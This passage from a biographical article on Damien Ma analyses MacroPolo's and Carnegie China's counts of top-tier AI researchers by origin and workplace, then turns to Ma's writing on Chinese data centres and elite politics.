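China was the largest source of top-tier researchers, with 29 percent of the sample, but nearly 60 percent of the sample worked or studied at American institutions. Chinese institutions had 10.6 percent and European institutions 10.2 percent. About two-thirds of the researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in another country. Of the Chinese researchers, 56 percent lived in the United States and 34 percent in China. Overall, 53 percent of the sample worked outside the country where they had been undergraduates.

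Among Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88 percent had stayed to work there and 10 percent had gone back to China. These figures combine recent graduates with people who had arrived decades earlier, so they are weak evidence of what the newest graduates would do. They also come from a much smaller group than the headline sample, since 29 percent of 675 is fewer than 200 people and not all of them had studied in America.

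The larger percentages are more reliable. For a simple random sample of 675, the margin of error on the 29 percent would be about 3.5 points. The true margin is wider, because MacroPolo sampled whole papers and coauthors often work in the same place. Even so, no plausible error would eliminate an American lead of nearly 50 points.

In an essay, Sheehan and Banerjee used the data to argue about immigration. The Trump administration was restricting visas for some Chinese students, and members of Congress wanted to go further. MacroPolo calculated that if the United States sent home every researcher of Chinese origin, it would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers, China would more than double its number, and the American lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. This assumes all these researchers would return to China. Many would surely go to Canada, Britain or Singapore instead, and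 Sheehan and Banerjee expected other countries to compete for them. The estimate of America's loss is therefore more believable than that of China's gain.

### Version 2.0

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the study with authors from NeurIPS 2022, keeping the same conference so that the results would be comparable. The Paulson Institute announced the update on 6 March 2024 in *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World’s Best and Brightest*, which quotes Henry Paulson but names no authors. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024) identifies Ruihan Huang as a lead author and AJ Cortese as another main author. Both were senior research associates at MacroPolo; Huang mainly studied Chinese elite politics and regulation, and Cortese had covered technology companies in Beijing. As before, Ma directed the think tank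 and explained the findings to the press.

The main results appear below beside those of the first edition. Most come from MacroPolo's text, and the later shares for American and Chinese institutions come from Sheehan and Zhuang.

| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 |
| Acceptance rate | 21.6% | 25.6% |
| Researchers of Chinese origin | 29% | 47% |
| Researchers at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
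| Researchers at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Americans and Chinese as a share of researchers at US institutions | 58% | 75% |
| Researchers working outside their country of origin | 53% | 42% |

The last row contains a small inconsistency. MacroPolo described the new figure as a fall of 13 points, which implies an earlier figure of 55 percent, but the figure published in 2020 was 53 percent.

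Mozur and Metz (2024) reported in the New York Times article *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* that the American lead had begun to slip. This is correct for shares, but the NeurIPS conference had almost doubled in size. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, American institutions had roughly a third more top-tier researchers than three years earlier, and Chinese institutions had nearly five times as many. It had also become a little easier to qualify as top-tier, since NeurIPS now accepted more than a quarter of submissions.

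Sheehan and Zhuang later remarked that version 2.0 did not show what percentage of Chinese researchers had stayed in China, but the published shares allow a rough estimate of the percentage at American institutions. Mozur and Metz report that people of Chinese origin made up 27 percent of the researchers at American institutions in the first edition and 38 percent in the second. Multiplying each figure by the American share of the whole sample gives about 16 percent of all top-tier researchers in both editions. But because China produced far more of the total in the second edition, the proportion of its researchers at American institutions fell from about 55 percent to about 34 percent.

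By the same calculation, most of the fall in the American share came from researchers who were neither American nor Chinese by origin. Those working at American institutions fell from about 25 percent of the sample to about 11 percent. Part of the reason is that more of India's top-tier researchers were working at home. Nearly all of them worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India.

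About 80 percent of researchers who attended graduate school in the United States still stayed there to work, MIT Technology Review reported, and 90 percent of those who attended graduate school in China stayed in China. Ma told Odd Lots that the choice of graduate school largely determined where people ended up. If he was right, the United States was losing ground mainly because fewer of these researchers came there to study.

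The share of elite authors who were of Chinese origin rose from about a tenth to 26 percent, just behind Americans at 28 percent, though most elite researchers still chose to work in the United States. Huawei joined the 25 leading institutions, which partly addresses the complaint that the tracker overlooked Chinese companies.

MacroPolo also broke the results down by region. *Regional Dives* reported that Japan had lost 85 percent of its top-tier researchers since 2019 and Singapore 65 percent, but warned that the samples were small. The whole Middle East had fewer than 35 people. A few researchers changing jobs could shift such percentages a lot, so they are poor evidence about any one country's policy.

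### Ma's explanations

Ma was cautious about why researchers had become less mobile. He said on Odd Lots that the pandemic had distorted those three years and that he could not separate its effects from those of immigration rules or better jobs at home. He was more confident about why China produced so many researchers, telling The New York Times that it had added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018.

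The new degree programmes are a weak explanation for the results in version 2.0 of the tracker. A four-year programme that opened in 2018 would have produced its first graduates in the summer of 2022, after the deadline for papers at that year's NeurIPS. Most of the Chinese authors in the sample must have begun their studies earlier, in computer science or mathematics, and the growth that Joy Dantong Ma measured was well under way by 2018. The programmes are better evidence of what Beijing wanted. Damien Ma noted that they did not concentrate on the technology behind chatbots, and he expected them to produce too many mid-level technicians, as earlier Chinese booms had done in other fields.

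He also expected China to put most of its effort into AI for factories, robots, energy and medicine, because he thought chatbots fitted badly with its system of government. Chinese companies did pursue those uses, but he underestimated their language models. By late 2025, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, many American startups were building products on Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. Other analysts have taken up the tracker's method, including AI World, which built on MacroPolo's work in its study of NeurIPS 2025.

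## MacroPolo's closure and the move to Carnegie China, 2025 to 2026

The Paulson Institute closed MacroPolo in 2025. In an undated notice on MacroPolo's website, the staff wrote that the think tank had ceased operations after eight years because the institute would focus its independent research on supporting its own programmes. They gave no other reason. MacroPolo launched in June 2017, which suggests that it closed in mid-2025, but the exact month is not on record. The staff archived the website, said they would publish no new work there, and hoped the old work would have "a long shelf life".

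### The altered archive

By 2026 the archive's address hosted a site called MacroPolo Archive, whose home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, describes it as "an independent research platform". The site offers a "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, but MacroPolo did not produce it, so citing it as MacroPolo's work would be a mistake. Carnegie China published the tracker's real successor in September 2026.

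The site's figures also fail simple checks. It puts the share of China-educated researchers working in China at 16 percent in 2019 and 11 percent now. MacroPolo's original figure for 2019 was 34 percent, and Sheehan and Zhuang, using the same data, put the share at Chinese institutions at 37 percent. The site's method supposedly covered every author of 9,087 papers at three conferences, but it yielded only 4,622 people, about one for every two papers, although most papers in the field have several authors. The share of top researchers trained in China is 47 percent on the home page and 38 percent on the tracker page. The tracker page also says that 72 percent of all China-educated researchers work in the United States, but in another article on the site, *China AI talent analysis*, the 72 percent refers only to those who left China.

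These errors reverse the trend. The altered site shows China keeping fewer of the researchers it educates, while Carnegie China found that it was keeping many more.

### What became of the researchers of 2019

Matt Sheehan, who had co-written the tracker's first edition, published a follow-up with Sophie Zhuang on 3 December 2025. Both worked for the Carnegie Endowment. The study appeared on the day Carnegie announced Ma's appointment, but he did not write it.

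Sheehan and Zhuang wanted to know whether Chinese researchers in America were going home in large numbers. The 2019 sample included 100 people of Chinese origin at American institutions, and the two looked up where each worked six years later. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

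The few who returned to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. The best known is Yang Zhilin, who graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars and developed the Kimi models.

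Sheehan and Zhuang had expected more departures. Since 2018 Chinese researchers had faced visa delays, the threat of a complete ban on Chinese students and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed. But the people in the sample already had places at American institutions in 2019, so the result is weak evidence of whether younger researchers still want to come or are able to. Sheehan and Zhuang thought fewer were coming, and Ma took up that question in 2026.

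### From adviser to director

Between MacroPolo and Carnegie, Ma advised two research firms. An Aspen Institute biography, which describes him as having run MacroPolo "until recently", lists him as a senior advisor at Aurora Macro Strategies, a firm that advises clients on economics and geopolitics. Gavekal's biography lists him as a senior adviser at Gavekal. Neither biography dates the role or describes the work. According to Carnegie's biography, he helped shape the content of such consultancies, which probably refers to one or both firms. He also continued to teach at Kellogg.

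The Carnegie Endowment's *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025) announced Ma's new post, which carries the endowed title of Maurice R. Greenberg Director's Chair. Ma would be based in Singapore and lead the centre's research, dialogues and policy discussions "from Beijing to Bangkok". In the announcement, Evan Feigenbaum, by then Carnegie's vice president for studies, called Ma "a builder and entrepreneur". Feigenbaum knew Ma's work well but was not a neutral judge of it, since he was Ma's former colleague and co-author.

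In his own statement, Ma called the phrase "rise of China" anachronistic because China had already arrived on the global stage and would shape the world like any superpower before it. He had made a similar point in the title of his 2020 book, *China's Economic Arrival*. Nine days after the statement, he was due to lead a private lunch discussion in Chicago. The Chicago Council advertised it in *Managing the Superpower Rivalry* as covering U.S.-China relations through 2028.

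### The talent count of 2026

Ma revived the tracker at Carnegie. On 23 September 2026, he and Binyi Yang published *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* with the Carnegie Endowment, calling it "AI Talent v3.0". They kept MacroPolo's method but used a far larger sample. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these researchers from first degree to current employer. Stan (2026) explained in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to the conference and enter their own details. AI tools processed the data, and people checked the results.

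| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Top researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Top researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |
| Leading institution | Google | Peking University |

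China had become the main workplace of top-tier researchers as well as their main source. Nearly all of those working in China had also studied there: about 39 percent of the whole sample (69 percent of 57 percent) had done both, out of the 41 percent who worked in the country. The United States depended much more on foreigners. Only 13 percent of the sample had an American first degree, but 34 percent worked in America, and the share of Chinese graduates among researchers there had risen by four points since 2022.

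Ma and Yang calculated that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures match the difference between the number of people working in each country and the number who earned their first degree there. They therefore include moves made at any point in a career, such as those of professors who emigrated decades ago, and don't show how many people moved between the two countries in 2025.

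Elsewhere in Asia, South Korea kept 77 percent of its researchers, and its technical university KAIST ranked third among institutions, behind Peking and Tsinghua. Two Singaporean universities entered the top 20. Europe kept 60 percent of its researchers, compared with 89 percent for the United States. ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the ranking.

The larger sample makes random error very small, but it may not be representative. MacroPolo had drawn papers at random, whereas Ma and Yang used people whose careers they could trace in full. If authors in China were about a fifth more likely than authors in America to have complete histories, that difference alone would account for the Chinese lead. *The Economist* made its own count of the same conference and, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, found that half of the researchers had started out in China, several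 percentage points below Ma and Yang's 57 percent. The gap could come from different methods or from a bias towards China in Ma and Yang's sample.

The figures for 2022 have also changed. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the American share that year as 46.4 percent, up from 42 percent in the earlier edition of the study. The American share has since fallen by 12 points from the new figure, or 8 from the old one, and China is ahead in 2025 on either basis.

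As in the previous edition, the American share fell while the conference grew. Assuming a steady number of authors per paper, the number from American institutions rose about 60 percent in three years, and the number from Chinese institutions more than tripled. Ma and Yang call the authors the "Navy Seals" of AI, which overstates how select a group of more than 25,000 people is.

### Why more researchers stay, and what Ma would change

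Ma and Yang offer two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay at home: China's AI companies have more jobs for them, and American visas have become harder to get, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma told reporters that China had built a "formidable" AI industry and that pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot was "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. Both reasons are plausible, but the study did not record why researchers chose where to work, so it cannot show which mattered more.

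In October he discussed the findings at the National Committee on United States-China Relations. The event summary, NCUSCR's *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), includes the question of how America could attract and keep such people. He gave an answer in *The Washington Post* the next month. According to a Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), Ma wanted the United States to revoke President Trump's first-term order restricting the entry of Chinese graduate students, and argued that America's rapid progress at the frontier of AI relied heavily on talent from China.

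His main example was the scientist He Kaiming, who studied at Tsinghua and in Hong Kong and then joined Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues developed ResNet, a design for very deep neural networks that influenced nearly all later generative AI. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and also works for Google DeepMind. Ma thought other countries would struggle to match China's supply of such people, because China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with about 500,000 in the United States.

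The case for revoking the order is reasonable but not proven. It fits Ma's earlier view that researchers tend to settle where they attend graduate school, in which case the United States probably loses a student turned away at 22 permanently. But the order was already in force from 2020, before the 2022 figures were collected, so it cannot by itself explain why more people stayed in China afterwards. Its effect may have been delayed, since students who could not start an American doctorate in 2020 or 2021 would have been writing papers in China by 2025. If Chinese jobs did more than the order to keep researchers in China, revoking it would bring back fewer of them than Ma hopes.

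### Data centres and surplus power

Ma's other substantial piece on technology is *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2026. He noticed that China's previous five-year energy plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build, while the new one refers repeatedly to "computing power" and treats it as a source of electricity demand to be connected directly to clean power plants.

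Ma concluded that Beijing hoped more data centres in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia would use surplus solar and wind power and reduce the pressure to export solar panels. China has more solar and wind capacity than its grid can use, and in the worst months operators must switch some of it off, a practice known as curtailment. The two regions have China's largest clusters of data centres and some of its highest curtailment. Solar panel exports had also annoyed other advanced economies. In March 2026 these exports reached a record 68 gigawatts, although Ma thought an energy crisis in the Middle East had caused much of that jump.

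The obstacle was China's lower spending on AI infrastructure. Goldman Sachs estimated that the largest American technology companies spent about eight times as much as the four largest Chinese ones, and Ma's estimate was similar. He suggested that Chinese companies spent less partly because they could use state-backed data centres, but said the question needed more research. He expected Chinese spending to rise as green data centres became a priority.

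The change of wording is good evidence of what planners want. The map is weaker evidence, because western provinces also offer cheap land and cheap coal power. Data centres also operate day and night, so they can run on solar and wind power alone only if they have storage; otherwise they need a backup supply.

Ma does not appear to have stated a public view on AI safety or AI regulation.

### Discipline and the succession

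Ma returned to elite politics, the subject of his first articles, in *The Spring and Autumn of Chinese Politics*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 22 October 2026. He argued that the Communist Party was entering the closest thing China has to a campaign season. The party will choose new leaders at its congress in the second half of 2027, and Ma considered it clear that Xi Jinping intended to stay for a fourth term, until 2032. He warned that Beijing's behaviour would be harder to read before the congress because domestic politics would influence it more than usual.

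His evidence was the agenda of the Fifth Plenum, due to open four days later. The Central Committee had dealt mainly with five-year economic plans at the previous two Fifth Plenums, but this one was to focus on party discipline, as a plenum in October 2016 had. Purges of senior officials followed the 2016 plenum, and then the end of presidential term limits. Ma advised readers to watch appointments, which he thought revealed more about the leaders' plans than other signs did.

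The purges continued. By 2 December, when Ma published *The Politics of Discipline Will Define China's 2027 "Campaign" Season* (2026) with the Carnegie Endowment, Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, had become the fourth member of the Politburo, the party's second-highest body, to be removed in about a year. Ma wrote that the Politburo had shrunk by 25 percent, but four of the 24 members chosen in 2022 is about 17 percent. Investigators had also targeted Huang Qifan, a former mayor of Chongqing who had retired eight years earlier.

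Ma argued that Xi had built a "discipline machine" with two purposes. One was to make fighting corruption a permanent part of how the party governs itself, through rules that prevent corruption, punishment that deters it and a culture in which officials no longer want to be corrupt. The other was to help Xi select officials. Those born in the 1950s and 1960s are retiring, and 40 percent of those recently promoted to full membership of the Central Committee were born in the 1970s. Xi hardly knows many of these people, so a clean record gives him a way to judge them.

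This reading is more pessimistic than Ma's in 2016, when he thought Xi might use the power gained from the anti-corruption campaign to push through economic reform. He now treats discipline as a lasting method of rule. His weakest claim is that the new test measures loyalty "to the cause" and not just to Xi. Xi defines the cause and controls the investigators, so outsiders have little way to tell the two loyalties apart. The vacancies at the top of the armed forces may offer some evidence. Five of the seven seats on the commission that controls the military were still empty in December, and Ma expected appointments made before the legislature meets in March 2027 to give the first useful clues.
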